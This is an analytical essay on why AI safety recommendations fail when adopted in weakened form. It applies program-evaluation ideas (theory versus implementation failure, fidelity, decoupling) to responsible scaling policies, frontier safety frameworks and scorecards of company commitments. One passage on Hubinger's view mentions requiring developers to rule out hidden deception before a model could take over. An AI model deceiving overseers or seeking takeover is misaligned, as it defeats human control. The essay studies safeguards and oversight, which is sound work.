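# Theory Failure and Implementation Failure When AI Safety Recommendations Are Adopted in Weakened Form

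## What the two kinds of failure are, and how advice gets diluted

Theory failure and implementation failure are two explanations for why a program does not achieve its purpose. In a theory failure, people carry out the program as intended, but it does not have the hoped-for effect. In an implementation failure, they do not carry it out as intended, so the idea behind it is never fully tested. Social researchers in program evaluation have used the distinction since the 1960s, mostly for schools, clinics and job training. It also applies to AI safety recommendations, which companies and governments often adopt only in part.

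Suppose a safety institute advises AI developers to test each new model for dangerous capabilities, and to hold back any model that fails until adequate safeguards are ready. One company adopts the testing but not the duty to hold back failing models. Its testers find that a new model could help a novice make a biological weapon. The company releases the model anyway, and someone uses it to do harm.

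A critic could say that the industry tried the institute's advice and it failed, and the institute could answer that nobody tried it. The institute has the stronger argument here, because the tests worked and the harm came after the company skipped the recommended pause. But the full advice remains untested, so the case does not show that it would have worked. The company might have paused for two weeks, added a weak filter and released the model with the same result, or a competitor might have released a similar model in the meantime.

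### Suchman, Weiss and the apples

The sociologist Edward Suchman distinguished theory failure from implementation failure in *Evaluative Research* (1967). Carol Weiss, who did much to spread the distinction, wrote in *Theory-Based Evaluation* (1997) that a program may fail because it does not put the intended activities into operation (implementation failure), or because the activities do not bring about the desired effects (theory failure). Astbury and Leeuw add in *Unpacking Black Boxes* (2010) that a program with a faulty theory will not produce the desired change however well people implement it.

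A textbook chapter, *The Essence of Program Theory*, illustrates the point with a program that gives every participant seven apples a week to improve their health. Suppose the participants end up no healthier than a control group. If staff delivered the apples but nobody ate them, or the apples were too small or unripe, we have learned nothing about whether apples are good for people. If the participants ate the apples and their vitamin C levels rose, but their health still did not improve, the theory is probably wrong. An evaluator can tell these situations apart only by writing down the steps between apple and health beforehand and collecting data on each. Evaluators call these steps, together with the assumptions behind them, a theory of change.

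Even then, there are other possible explanations. Chen, another founder of this approach, pointed out that a finding of failure by itself may also mean that the treatment was too weak or the measurement too insensitive to detect its effect.

Crossing the quality of the theory with the quality of the execution gives four combinations.

| Theory | Execution | What happens with the apples | Diagnosis |
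| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sound | Good | People eat them and become healthier | Success for the predicted reason |
| Sound | Poor | They rot in a warehouse | Implementation failure |
| Unsound | Good | People eat them and stay as they were | Theory failure |
| Unsound | Poor | They rot, and would not have helped anyway | Implementation failure on the surface; better delivery would change nothing |

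The data are the same in both rows with poor execution, so an implementation failure is not evidence for or against the theory.

The table leaves out programs that succeed for a reason the theory did not predict. Participants might eat the apples and become healthier even though their vitamin C levels don't change, perhaps because a chemical in the skin helped or because the apples displaced potato chips. The textbook chapter reasonably classes this as a theory failure, since anyone who copied the program using another source of vitamin C might lose the benefit. *Carol Weiss and Program Theory*, an essay by a working evaluator, reports that participants sometimes gained most from parts the designers had not thought critical, while the centrepiece did nothing. Diluting a recommendation can therefore remove the part that worked. If a testing rule prevents harm mainly because it leads a company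 to hire security staff, an adopter who keeps the well-known tests but cuts the staff will lose most of the benefit.

Evaluators disagree on where implementation failure ends and theory failure begins. In Suchman's *Evaluating Educational Programs* (1969), an activity influences an intermediate process, which in turn produces the desired effect. Suchman called a break at the first link "program failure" and a break at the second "theory failure". An obesity clinic is a program failure if patients attend but lose no weight, and a theory failure if they lose weight but have as much heart disease as before. By Weiss's summary, a clinic that ran as planned without anyone losing weight would already be a theory failure. The textbook chapter uses "engagement or adherence failure" for apples that are delivered but not eaten, and reserves "implementation failure" for apples that never arrive.

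A test report that managers read and disregard is the AI safety counterpart of an uneaten apple. Whether it counts as theory failure or implementation failure depends on what the institute recommended. If the institute had asked only for tests and trusted managers to act on bad results, the company would have done everything asked of it, and the theory would have failed because knowing the results did not lead managers to act. But the institute asked for a duty to hold back, and the company dropped that part of the measure, so this is an implementation failure. Weiss's distinction handles this case better than Suchman's because it depends on whether the adopter did what the recommender proposed.

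Defenders of a theory could use the distinction to excuse any failure. Chatterjee, Olsen and Holland (1976), in *Evaluation Research*, argued that when a program does not change the process it targets, evaluators should question the theory as well as recording a "program failure". In one of their cases, a Florida county set up a scheme to coordinate services for patients leaving state mental hospitals. Only 71.9% of its patients received services from community agencies, compared with 91.7% in a county with no coordinator, and 46.9% returned to hospital, compared with 38.5%. On the standard definitions this looks like an implementation failure, because fewer of the scheme's patients got services. Chatterjee and colleagues thought it also counted against the belief that setting up a coordinating mechanism gets services to people. Their point is fair, but how strongly a failure counts against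 a theory depends on how often it recurs. One company dropping a clause from a recommendation is little evidence against the clause, but if every adopter drops it, the advice probably rested on a false assumption about adopters.

### The theory of doing and the theory of effect

Weiss also distinguished implementation theory from program theory. The names are easy to confuse with the two kinds of failure, but both are theories about how a program gets results, and most programs contain both. Implementation theory assumes that the results will come if people deliver the program as planned, with enough quality and intensity. Program theory concerns the mechanism, which is the response that the program's activities produce. In Weiss's example of a contraceptive counselling program, the activity is counselling, and the mechanism might be knowledge, greater confidence, or a weakened taboo against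 family planning.

Evaluators often measure only how a program was delivered. Weiss cited a heart-health program for schoolchildren whose evaluators recorded how many lessons teachers completed and how much they altered them, but did not examine the psychological changes through which the lessons were supposed to work. Ten years later, in an introduction to a reprint of Weiss's chapter, Rogers (2007) found that many organisations that claimed to use program theory still tracked only delivery.

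For a rule on testing AI models, the implementation theory would be that a company sets thresholds, runs the tests and reports to senior staff. The program theory would explain why a report would change a decision to release. A public promise might make release embarrassing, or directors might fear liability. The difference matters when an adopter removes parts of the rule, because keeping test results secret would weaken the effect of embarrassment but might not affect liability. Counting published policies and completed tests cannot show which mechanism, if any, is at work.

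Such chains are usually longer than they look. In *Nothing as Practical as Good Theory* (1995), Weiss broke the theory of a job-training program for disadvantaged youth into fifteen assumptions. Some were about the program itself, such as whether trainers would turn up, and others were about people it did not control, such as whether employers would hire the trainees. Weiss thought these many weak links explained why even the best such programs raised employment by perhaps 5 to 10 percent. "In a sense, all policy is theory," Weiss wrote, because every policy rests on the claim that doing one thing will bring about another.

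### Policies without practice, and practice without results

Scholars of organisations separately developed a similar pair of ideas. They use "decoupling" to describe a gap between an organisation's formal policy and what it does. Bromley and Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, argued that this gap had drawn attention away from a more consequential one between means and ends, where an organisation follows its policy but the activity has little bearing on the goal. They linked the means-ends gap to growing internal complexity, perpetual reform and the diversion of resources from core goals.

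The gap between policy and practice corresponds roughly to implementation failure, and the gap between means and ends corresponds roughly to theory failure. The match is loose because adopters also decide what a practice means. For *Decoupling revisited*, Bromley, Hwang and Powell (2012) interviewed the leaders of 200 nonprofits in the San Francisco Bay Area. Ninety-three had a strategic plan or were writing their first, and the documents they called strategic plans differed remarkably. Some organisations lacked the will or the capacity to use their plans, while others made planning a routine with only a weak link to their main purpose. Bromley and colleagues observed that a new practice enters an organisation without a clear definition or use, so its members have to work one out. Some of what looks like evasion of safety advice will be this kind of interpretation, since a developer that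 agrees to "adequate" testing still has to decide what is adequate.

Pressure to comply does not necessarily help. In their review *From Policy-Practice to Means-Ends Decoupling in Organizations*, Jabbouri, Schneckenberg and Truong (2022) described how closer monitoring leads organisations to implement policies they had adopted for show, but they may still miss the goal. In *Means versus Ends in Opaque Institutional Fields*, a paper on voluntary sustainability standards such as labels for timber and fish, Wijen (2014) argued that closing the gap between policy and practice can widen the gap between practice and goal. Standard-setters write concrete, uniform rules to prevent cheating when outsiders can hardly observe what firms do or trace its effects, but such rules fit varied circumstances badly and stifle the adopters' own judgement. Wijen offers a conceptual argument, not a measurement,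 but it carries over to AI fairly naturally. A fixed list of tests is easier to check than a duty to look for danger, but the tests may miss the danger.

### From programs to recommendations

The apple program's managers can order more apples, but a recommender (the person or body that proposes a safety measure) can't order the adopter (the company or government that takes it up) to do more. Wijen's standards are a closer comparison, since firms join them voluntarily, negotiate their content and may be tempted to use the label without doing what the standards require.

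This adds a stage between advice and action. The adopter first rewrites the advice as its own policy, then either carries out that policy or does not. The company in the opening case may have followed its policy fully, because the policy contained no duty to hold back. If so, an auditor who compared its conduct with its policy would find full compliance. Fidelity, meaning how closely an adopter's actions match what the recommender proposed, therefore has to be measured against the original advice. Diluted adoption means taking up a recommendation with parts removed, requirements lowered, enforcement dropped or exits added, and it can occur at either stage.

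Most of the examples come from AI companies' own policies. A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy for assessing and managing catastrophic risks from its most capable models. Anthropic published the first in September 2023 and called it a Responsible Scaling Policy. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, lists version 3.0 of that policy, from February 2026, in its index *Published company policies*. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to write such frameworks, and four more joined later.

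Many frameworks rest on if-then commitments. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) defines these as promises that if a model has a specified capability, specific safeguards must be in place, with deployment or development delayed if necessary. Companies can make such promises voluntarily, and regulators could enforce them.

The White House voluntary commitments came slightly earlier, in July 2023. Seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, promised the Biden administration that they would test models internally and externally before release, protect unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and report publicly on what their systems could do. Other companies signed later.

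Advice of this sort loses strength in six main ways:

- Narrower scope: Samsung signed the Seoul commitments, and METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists its framework as one for on-device AI.
- Lower requirement: Google DeepMind's 2024 framework left the choice of safeguards at each capability level to case-by-case judgement, where OpenAI and Anthropic had specified them in advance, as the Carnegie Endowment noted.
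- No enforcement: the White House commitments carried no penalty of their own for a company that broke them.
- Later date: the original sixteen Seoul signatories were to have frameworks by a summit in France in February 2025, but METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counted only twelve published by December 2025, even with the four later signatories included.
- Exit clause: if a model outran its safeguards, Google DeepMind would pause "or implement additional protocols".
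- Fewer adopters: eight of the twelve frameworks in METR's count included conditions for halting development.

Not every item on the list shows bad faith. Google DeepMind, for instance, said it intended to match safeguards to capability levels in a later version. Some wording is also too vague to classify. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which scored all twelve, found commitments so vague that outsiders struggle to tell whether companies have kept them. Still, the opening case is realistic. In METR's December 2025 count, which predates Anthropic's revision, Naver, Amazon and xAI had conditions for halting deployment but not development, Magic and NVIDIA had conditions for halting development but not deployment, and Cohere had neither.

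## Stating what the recommendation claimed: the scaling policies of 2023

Some of those frameworks have no condition for halting development, and how much that matters depends on what the pause was for. If companies were meant to stop when their safeguards fell behind, a framework without a pause has lost a core component, meaning a part the rest shouldn't be expected to work without. If the pause was mainly meant to make companies hurry with their safeguards, or to give lawmakers something to copy, a framework without it might still achieve part of its purpose. The people who designed and promoted the first Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs) in 2023 now disagree about which purpose the pause was meant to serve.

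Evaluators try to avoid such disputes by writing down a program's theory beforehand, as with the apples. A stated theory helps separate the two kinds of failure. It also helps show whether people are running the program under suitable conditions, as Bickman argued in work that Chen cites in *Method and Theory in Program Evaluation*. Chen also cites Wholey, who thought an evaluation was less likely to be useful if the program had unclear objectives or no testable assumptions linking its parts.

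When a policy has already disappointed people, the theory also has to come from documents that predate the disappointment, because memory is unreliable. Supporters tend to remember the aims that worked out, and critics tend to remember the promises that did not, so they test different claims and each side can be right about its own. In 2026, commenters on the LessWrong copy of *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an essay by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, argued over how far to trust recollections of what one critic had said in the past. One view was that matching accounts from two or three people would be quite good evidence. The objections were hearsay, conflicts of interest, hindsight bias and selective reporting.

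### How to reconstruct a theory

The reconstruction takes four steps, all based on what the recommender wrote at the time:

1. Write out the causal chain, from what the adopter does to the result the recommender hoped for.
2. Mark the core components. For each part, ask whether the recommender still expected the result without it. Exit clauses help here, because few recommenders would let adopters waive a part they thought indispensable.
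3. List the conditions under which the recommender expected the chain to hold, such as reliable tests or a government willing to act.
4. State what the recommender assumed about adopters, including what they would do once compliance became expensive.

In later work, Chen sorts the links in a program's theory into an action model and a change model. The action model covers delivery: which organisation runs the program, who does the work and for whom, what they do, and what outside support they need. The change model covers effects: the program alters some determinant, such as a habit or an incentive, which in turn produces the outcome. In the apple program, the warehouse and the drivers belong to the action model, and the vitamin C to the change model.

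The split resembles Weiss's distinction between implementation theory and program theory, but the action model explicitly includes the adopter's resources and surroundings, which is useful when the adopter is a company with rivals. Roughly, a failure in the action model is an implementation failure, and a failure in the change model is a theory failure. This rule does not hold when the recommender based the action model on a false belief about adopters, because then the advice was also at fault.

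### What METR proposed

METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* came out on 26 September 2023, a week after Anthropic's first policy took effect. METR, then called ARC Evals, had advised Anthropic on that policy. In the paper, METR asked each developer to decide which observations would show that further scaling was unsafe, which protections would contain the danger, how it would test for early warning signs, how it would respond if a model passed the limits before the protections were ready, and how outsiders could check that it kept its commitments.

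METR illustrated this with a model that could help people make biological weapons. The developer would need to stop users from getting such help and secure the model's weights against theft. It would not deploy the model, even internally, if it could not prevent misuse, and it would avoid developing further models with such capabilities until it could secure the weights.

METR also described the steps that it thought it realistic to hope for after that. Put together, the chain runs as follows:

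1. A developer states its limits and the protections it would need beyond them.
2. It tests its models for early signs that they are approaching the limits.
3. Because it wants to keep scaling, it gets the protections ready in time.
4. If it cannot, it pauses until it can.
5. Within a few months other developers adopt policies of their own, outsiders compare and criticise them, and the policies improve.
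6. Governments draw on the tested practices, and hire the people who ran them, to make better rules for everyone.

Stating limits, testing and pausing are a developer's actions, so they belong to the action model. The change model contains the expected results: the wish to keep scaling will speed up work on protections, a pause will keep dangerous models from being built or released, and rivals and governments will follow. METR had no authority over any of these parties, so the later links in the chain were predictions about how they would react.

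METR's main condition for RSPs to work was that evaluations be sufficiently accurate. It warned that the science of evaluations was so new that developers might not be able to catch early signs of danger without constant false alarms. It also worried about "lack of fidelity in communication" over what an RSP must do to prevent risk, so it foresaw at least one way the recommendation could be diluted.

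The most optimistic estimate also assumed international coordination to regulate AI. Paul Christiano, whom METR credited with much of the idea, wrote in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* (2023) that a very good RSP could reduce risk perhaps tenfold if developers implemented it effectively. A commenter called this figure wild, arguing that even if the tests worked almost perfectly, they would probably lead to a pause of a few years at most, and that a strong international treaty would lower the risk of catastrophe only from about 60% to about 50%. Christiano replied that a very good RSP would in effect require a much longer pause if making AI safe turned out to be extremely difficult, and that his figure assumed international coordination. The figure is therefore weak evidence of what a few companies with voluntary policies could achieve, and neither supporters nor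 critics should judge those policies by it. Christiano worried most about the action model, namely whether developers would adopt good policies and carry them out.

METR recognised that if a cautious developer stopped scaling while its rivals carried on, the least careful companies could end up in front, so it suggested an exit, now called the escape clause. A developer might in some scenarios continue scaling if it believed that the risks from other developers were unacceptably high and had exhausted every other way of preventing them, including intensive advocacy for regulation. It would then have to tell its employees, board and the authorities that it was using the clause and that its own scaling was no longer safe. METR thought a policy with this exit would still require rigorous testing, push companies to improve their protections and serve as a step towards regulation.

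So a pause by one developer acting alone was not a core component of METR's theory. Testing was a core component, and admitting the danger arguably was too, since METR required it of any developer that used the exit.

Even a document from the time needs an exact date, because METR edited the page on 26 October 2023 after readers complained. In the original, cross-posted as *ARC Evals Responsible Scaling Practices*, METR called RSPs one of the most promising ways to reduce the risk of major AI catastrophes. In the edited text, METR said it expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient and did not intend them as a substitute for regulation. METR also softened its claim about what adoption signals. In the wording preserved by a September link post, *ARC Evals Responsible Scaling Policies*, adoption signals that a developer "will in fact identify" the point at which scaling becomes too dangerous.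 By late October, adoption would "ideally" signal how likely the developer was to do so. A critic who relies on the September wording will therefore hold METR to a stronger claim than a supporter who relies on the October wording.

### What Anthropic promised

Anthropic's (2023) policy was stricter than METR had asked for on one point, the exit. Version 1.0 sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely based on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs. Anthropic committed to pause scaling or delay deployment whenever it could not comply with the safety procedures for the level its models had reached. It would test for the next level after every fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure of training effort that also counts better methods. It aimed to set the tests to trigger early enough to leave a sixfold margin. It also promised to manage its finances so that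 it could support a pause.

METR's exit clause applied when rivals in general were scaling dangerously, while Anthropic's applied only in an "extreme emergency". One example was a rogue state scaling so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent, if AI would help in the defence. Anthropic would loosen its restrictions only in consultation with governments, and would make its case in public as far as possible. In a footnote, it said that other companies' dangerous models would not make it acceptable for its own to be dangerous.

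Anthropic kept the right to amend the policy. Its board could approve changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a panel of outsiders with no financial stake in the company. Anthropic expected most changes to be incremental, such as adding a new level or adjusting the tests. But its announcement called the commitments a "current best guess" and said the company would almost certainly need to correct course rapidly.

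Anthropic later broadened its exception. Williams and Freund's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (2026) notes that the second version of the policy, from October 2024, allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protections. That is much closer to METR's clause, but it isn't evidence of what Anthropic promised in 2023.

### Three accounts of the theory

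The dispute peaked in February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. Holden Karnofsky, who had worked with METR on the idea in 2023 and led the revision at Anthropic, then listed three original goals. RSPs were meant to act as a forcing function that pushed companies to work urgently on safeguards, to serve as a testbed for practices that regulators could adopt, and to build a shared understanding of the risks and possible remedies. By this account, a substantial voluntary pause was never a core goal, and the plan did not include getting responsible developers to slow down alone.

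The 2023 texts mostly support Karnofsky. METR described RSPs as a testbed in almost the same terms, and its escape clause makes little sense if its main aim was for one company to stop alone. In *We're Not Ready* (2023), Karnofsky hoped that RSPs would create wide agreement that a pause would be right under certain conditions, and expected this to make well-enforced regulation easier to get. Karnofsky also wrote that "RSPs alone are not enough". The same post disclosed Karnofsky's marriage to Anthropic's president. The marriage is a reason to prefer the 2023 text to Karnofsky's current recollection, though the two agree fairly well here.

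They agree less on how the forcing function was supposed to work. In 2026 Karnofsky said that it did not need ironclad commitments, because a company would find it embarrassing to miss a standard it had set in public. Anthropic's 2023 announcement described a stronger incentive, in which solving safety problems would "unlock further scaling". In *Dario Amodei's prepared remarks from the UK AI Safety Summit* (2023), Anthropic's chief executive similarly advised other companies to make staff expect that missing a safety deadline would directly affect the company's ability to train models and ship products on time. Staff will expect that only if they think the company might stop. A credible prospect of a pause may therefore have been a core component of the forcing function, even if nobody wanted a pause for its own sake.

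Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who helped draft the first policy, gave a different emphasis in 2026, saying that the theory had always depended heavily on RSPs turning into regulation. Hubinger's *RSPs are pauses done right* (2023) supports this account. It describes a sequence in which developers commit to stop scaling when their models reach certain capabilities, and governments see the system working and use it as the basis for "hard regulation". Eventually, the rules would require developers to understand a model well enough to rule out hidden deception before scaling past the point where it might be able to take over, and developers who could not do this would stay blocked. Hubinger called for mandatory RSPs for all AI labs. Amodei's remarks also support this account, since they present RSPs as a prototype for regulation rather than a replacement for it.

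But Hubinger also presented the chain as only one story of success, and did not expect it to happen by default. That makes the theory hard to refute, because a defender can always point to another story. Hubinger also treated the pause as more than a route to legislation, and urged supporters of an AI pause to write their conditions for resuming development into RSPs. In a comment under *We're Not Ready*, Hubinger told a critic that the conditions under which Anthropic committed to pausing were "very clear". In 2026, Hubinger defended this as a claim about the clarity of the text, not about whether Anthropic might change it. The critic had complained about clarity, so the defence is accurate on that point. Still, Hubinger's 2023 post presented regulation as the next step after the developers' promises, not as a condition of them, so a reader at the time had little reason to think that the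 promises would lapse without it.

The third account comes from Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong. In remarks quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz, Habryka said that Anthropic employees had said more than a dozen times that the policy was binding, and that some had said they were ready to pause if they could not protect their models from state-backed hackers. Nobody can check private conversations against a published text, but the impression Habryka describes predates the dispute. When xAI and Meta still had no public safety policies, a commenter on *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit* complained that Anthropic's staff often talked as if the company would pause, and doubted that it would. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (October 2024) described the original as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.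 Karnofsky has accepted that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself.

Version 1.0 supports Habryka on the wording of the promise, which was firm and allowed only a narrow exception. It does not show that Anthropic could never take the promise back, because the amendment procedure was public. In October 2023, a commenter on Hubinger's post objected that both METR and Anthropic let companies break their commitments for fear of losing the race to a less careful competitor. The objection overstated what Anthropic's first version allowed, but it described METR's proposal fairly and predicted Anthropic's second version well.

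The disagreement between Karnofsky and Habryka is partly about two different documents. Karnofsky's account fits what METR recommended, which was a conditional promise, while Habryka's fits what Anthropic published, which was a nearly unconditional one. Anyone measuring dilution from 2023 onwards has to take this difference into account.

Anthropic (2026) gave its own version of the theory when it announced its revised policy. It listed an internal forcing function, a "race to the top" in which other companies would adopt similar policies, growing agreement about risks, and a hope that governments would help with the most demanding safeguards, which one company might find impossible to achieve alone. The 2023 announcement explicitly includes the race to the top. In 2023, however, Anthropic attributed the difficulty of the higher levels to unsolved research problems. It may well have had both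 difficulties in mind at the time, but an evaluator should mark the hope about governments as a later addition unless an earlier document turns up.

### How the choice of theory changes the verdict

The three accounts give three theories that a judge could test.

| Candidate theory | Claim | Theory failure | Implementation failure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Brake (Habryka's account) | A developer stops when its safeguards fall behind, and this lowers the risk | It stops, but the risk stays as high because rivals carry on | Its safeguards fall behind and it continues, or it withdraws the promise |
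| Forcing function and testbed (Karnofsky's account) | Public standards make developers build safeguards sooner, give regulators practices to copy and spread understanding of the risks | Developers set clear standards and test against them, but their safeguards are no better than they would have been, or regulators and rivals learn nothing useful | Developers leave the standards vague, skip the tests or keep the results to themselves |
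| Route to regulation (Hubinger's account) | Governments turn voluntary policies into binding rules for every developer | Developers adopt strong policies, but governments do not act on them | Too few developers adopt strong policies to give governments a model |

Suppose a developer tests its models carefully and builds better safeguards than it otherwise would have, but deletes its promise to pause before ever having to keep it. Several rivals have also adopted strong policies, but no government has made pausing compulsory. If the policy was a brake, this is an implementation failure, and nobody has learned whether a pause would have reduced the risk. If it was a forcing function, it has succeeded so far, although embarrassment will be the only pressure on the developer from now on. If it was a route to regulation, the theory has failed, because developers adopted the policies and lawmakers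 did not respond. Lawmakers play the same role here as the employers in Weiss's job-training program.

The forcing-function theory is the easiest to defend after the fact, because it claims only that safeguards are better than they would otherwise have been, and nobody can observe the alternative. This is grounds for suspicion when a defender adopts the theory late, but not for rejecting it here, since METR had put most of it in writing in 2023. METR's advice should be judged by its own text, including the escape clause, while any judgement of whether Anthropic kept its word should start from version 1.0 of Anthropic's policy, which had a much narrower escape clause.

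## Measuring how much of a recommendation was adopted

After choosing the text to judge an adopter by, an evaluator measures how much of it the adopter took up. A yes-or-no answer is rarely enough. For example, a company that tests some of its models some of the time has partly adopted a testing rule.

Researchers who evaluate prevention programs, such as drug education in schools, have long had the same problem, and for years most of them ignored it. *Program integrity in primary and early secondary prevention* (Dane and Schneider, 1998) reviewed 162 evaluations published between 1980 and 1994. Only 39 specified a procedure for documenting whether staff had run the program as planned, and only 13 of those used this information in analysing the results. Outcomes were often worse where staff had followed the plan less closely. In the 123 evaluations without such a procedure, there was no documented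 way to tell whether a disappointing result was a theory failure or an implementation failure.

### Four aspects of fidelity

Dane and Schneider split fidelity into several aspects, which Carroll, Patterson and colleagues (2007), in *A conceptual framework for implementation fidelity*, later rearranged. Four of them carry over well to safety commitments. Applied to the safety institute's advice in the opening example, they are:

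- Adherence is whether the adopter carries out each part. The company in that example dropped the duty to hold back failing models.
- Amount is how often and for how long. A developer that promised to test at intervals during training but tested only finished models would be doing less of the same thing.
- Quality is how well people do the work. Testers can put a few questions about pathogens to a model, or spend weeks trying to draw out everything it can do.
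- Reach is how many of the intended models and companies the measure covers. A rule may apply to models on public sale and miss the ones that a developer's own staff use.

Carroll and colleagues count amount and reach as parts of adherence, and treat quality as one of several influences on it. For safety commitments, it seems better to score quality separately, because a weak test can fully satisfy a commitment's wording.

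Older lists of the aspects of fidelity also included identifying a program's core components. Carroll and colleagues pointed out that which components are core is a fact about the program, and that it determines how strict an evaluator should be. Adopters can adapt a program to local conditions as long as they keep its core components. If nobody knows which components are core, adopters need to keep the whole program.

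The best way to find out which parts of a recommendation produce its effect is to compare results across many places that kept different parts. Nobody can do this yet for frontier safety frameworks, because there are only a dozen or so and no agreed measure of success. The fallback is to ask the designers, and reading METR's 2023 paper for its core components is roughly equivalent to that. A company that keeps 80% of the parts may not get 80% of the effect, so an evaluator should score every part of a safety recommendation and report the likely core components separately.

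### Three gaps

A fidelity score also depends on which two things the evaluator compares. Advice can lose strength between the recommendation and the adopter's written policy, between the written policy and what the adopter does, and between an early version of the policy and a later one.

Suppose a recommender asks a company to do five things: test every model before release, bring in outside testers, publish the results, hold back models that fail, and pay for a yearly audit. In 2024 the company writes a policy containing the first four. It runs its own tests and publishes the results, but it never hires outside testers, and it releases a model that failed. In 2026 it cuts the policy down to the two things it already does.

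| Standard of comparison | Score in 2024 | Score in 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The company's policy at the time | 2 of 4 (50%) | 2 of 2 (100%) |
| The company's 2024 policy | 2 of 4 (50%) | 2 of 4 (50%) |
| The original recommendation | 2 of 5 (40%) | 2 of 5 (40%) |

The company behaved the same way in both years, but its compliance with its own policy doubled because it had withdrawn two promises. An auditor who had only the 2026 policy would find nothing wrong. A reader who also had the 2024 version would notice the withdrawn promises, but would need the original recommendation to see that the company had never accepted the recommended audit.

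Practice can also be better than policy. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks*, which scores companies' frameworks on 65 criteria drawn from established risk-management standards, notes that a company with fewer public commitments may have stronger internal processes. Its scores are therefore evidence about the first gap but don't settle the second. On the third gap, it documents specific revisions that made commitments vaguer or weaker, apparently without explanation.

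### Scoring the White House commitments

The most detailed attempt to measure the second gap is *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), which scored the 16 companies that signed the eight commitments the White House secured in 2023. These companies had agreed to the government's text as it stood, so there was no separate written policy that could have weakened it.

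Wang and colleagues broke the commitments into 30 indicators, each an excerpt from the original wording. The commitment on model weights became three indicators, for cybersecurity practices, a program to detect insider threats, and limits on which staff can access the weights. A company earned one point if its own public documents showed that it had done what the excerpt described, and zero otherwise. The researchers considered evidence up to 31 December 2024 and excluded leaks, press reports and outside analysis.

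Two of the researchers independently scored all 480 pairs of company and indicator. They agreed on 363 of them (75.6%), and the whole team settled the rest by discussion. Two people scoring at random would have agreed on about half, so this is respectable but not impressive. Wang and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to the wording of the commitments. For example, it is hard to say what would count as "advancing privacy".

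OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of the 30 points (83%), followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Apple, which signed only in July 2024, came last with 13%. The average is 54% in the published abstract but 53.3% in the paper's results section. The seven companies that signed first, in July 2023, averaged 69%, while the eight that signed that September averaged 45%. Both groups had more than 15 months to publish evidence, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's normal business practices already fitted the commitments better. If so, high scores partly reflect what companies would have done anyway.

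Companies did worst on model weight security, with an average of 17%. Eleven of the 16 scored zero, including Meta, Nvidia and Apple. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each earned two of the three points, and only Anthropic described a program for insider risk. (The results section also gives an average of 22.9%, which cannot be right. Even if all five companies that scored anything had matched the top three, the average would have been about 21%.)

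A zero in this study means the researchers found no adequate public evidence. Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required companies to publish what they did, so a company could have fully kept several of the others and still scored zero on them. This matters most for security, because a detailed account of a company's defences could help a thief. Wang and colleagues accept this, but argue that companies could probably disclose more without harm, since at least one company met each of the three indicators. That is a good argument for more disclosure, but the 17% score is still not an estimate of how well companies guard their weights.

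Other scores are probably too generous. The commitment on provenance, which covers watermarks and other ways of identifying AI-generated sound and images, had the highest average at 92%. But eight companies got full marks without developing any audio or image models. Provenance accounts for four of the 30 indicators, so this could raise a company's total by up to 13 percentage points. Companies without a relevant product were also scored inconsistently, since some that largely do not develop models got zeros on weight security.

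Companies could also earn credit easily where a commitment required little. All 16 got a point for joining an information-sharing forum because they belonged to a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got the point for sharing information with the government, because they had agreements giving the institute direct access to their models. Meta's partnerships with child-safety organisations earned it the point for protecting children, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

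Yes-or-no points mostly measure adherence and show much less about amount or quality, since a brief internal test can earn the same point as a long one. Reach is also hard to score because the White House changed it between signings. The July 2023 text covered only models more powerful overall than any already released, so it would not have applied to new models from a company that stayed behind the leaders. The September text covered any model more powerful than the signatory's own best. Wang and colleagues avoided the problem by scoring every company on its flagship model, which makes the companies easier to compare but may hold some of them to more than they promised.

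### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) draws on more kinds of evidence, including news reports, safety benchmarks and a survey that five of the nine companies answered. Its summer 2026 edition uses 37 indicators in six domains and covers evidence up to 3 June. Seven outside reviewers gave each company letter grades in the domains they knew best. Each reviewer decided how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute averaged their grades.

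| Company | Overall grade | Grade for safety framework | Seoul commitments |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | C+ | B− | Signed, framework published |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | Signed, framework published |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | Signed, framework published |
| Meta | D+ | C− | Signed, framework published |
| Z.ai | D− | D− | Signed, no framework |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | D− | Not signed |
| xAI | F | D | Signed, framework published |
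| DeepSeek | F | F | Not signed |
| Mistral | F | F | Signed, no framework |

These grades measure companies against what the reviewers consider good practice, not how fully they adopted any particular recommendation. DeepSeek and Mistral both got an F for their safety frameworks because neither had published one. Mistral had promised at Seoul to write one, so its F marks an implementation failure. DeepSeek had made no such promise and hadn't adopted the recommendation.

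The index is more useful on the third gap. The reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached danger thresholds. Anthropic had replaced its commitment with a promise to consider a pause under conditions that depend on its competitors. OpenAI's 2025 framework allows it to adjust its safeguards in response to the risk other developers create, provided it acknowledges this publicly, avoids raising the overall risk of severe harm, and keeps its own safeguards more protective than theirs. One reviewer judged that Google DeepMind had in effect voided its earlier commitments, though these already included an exit clause.

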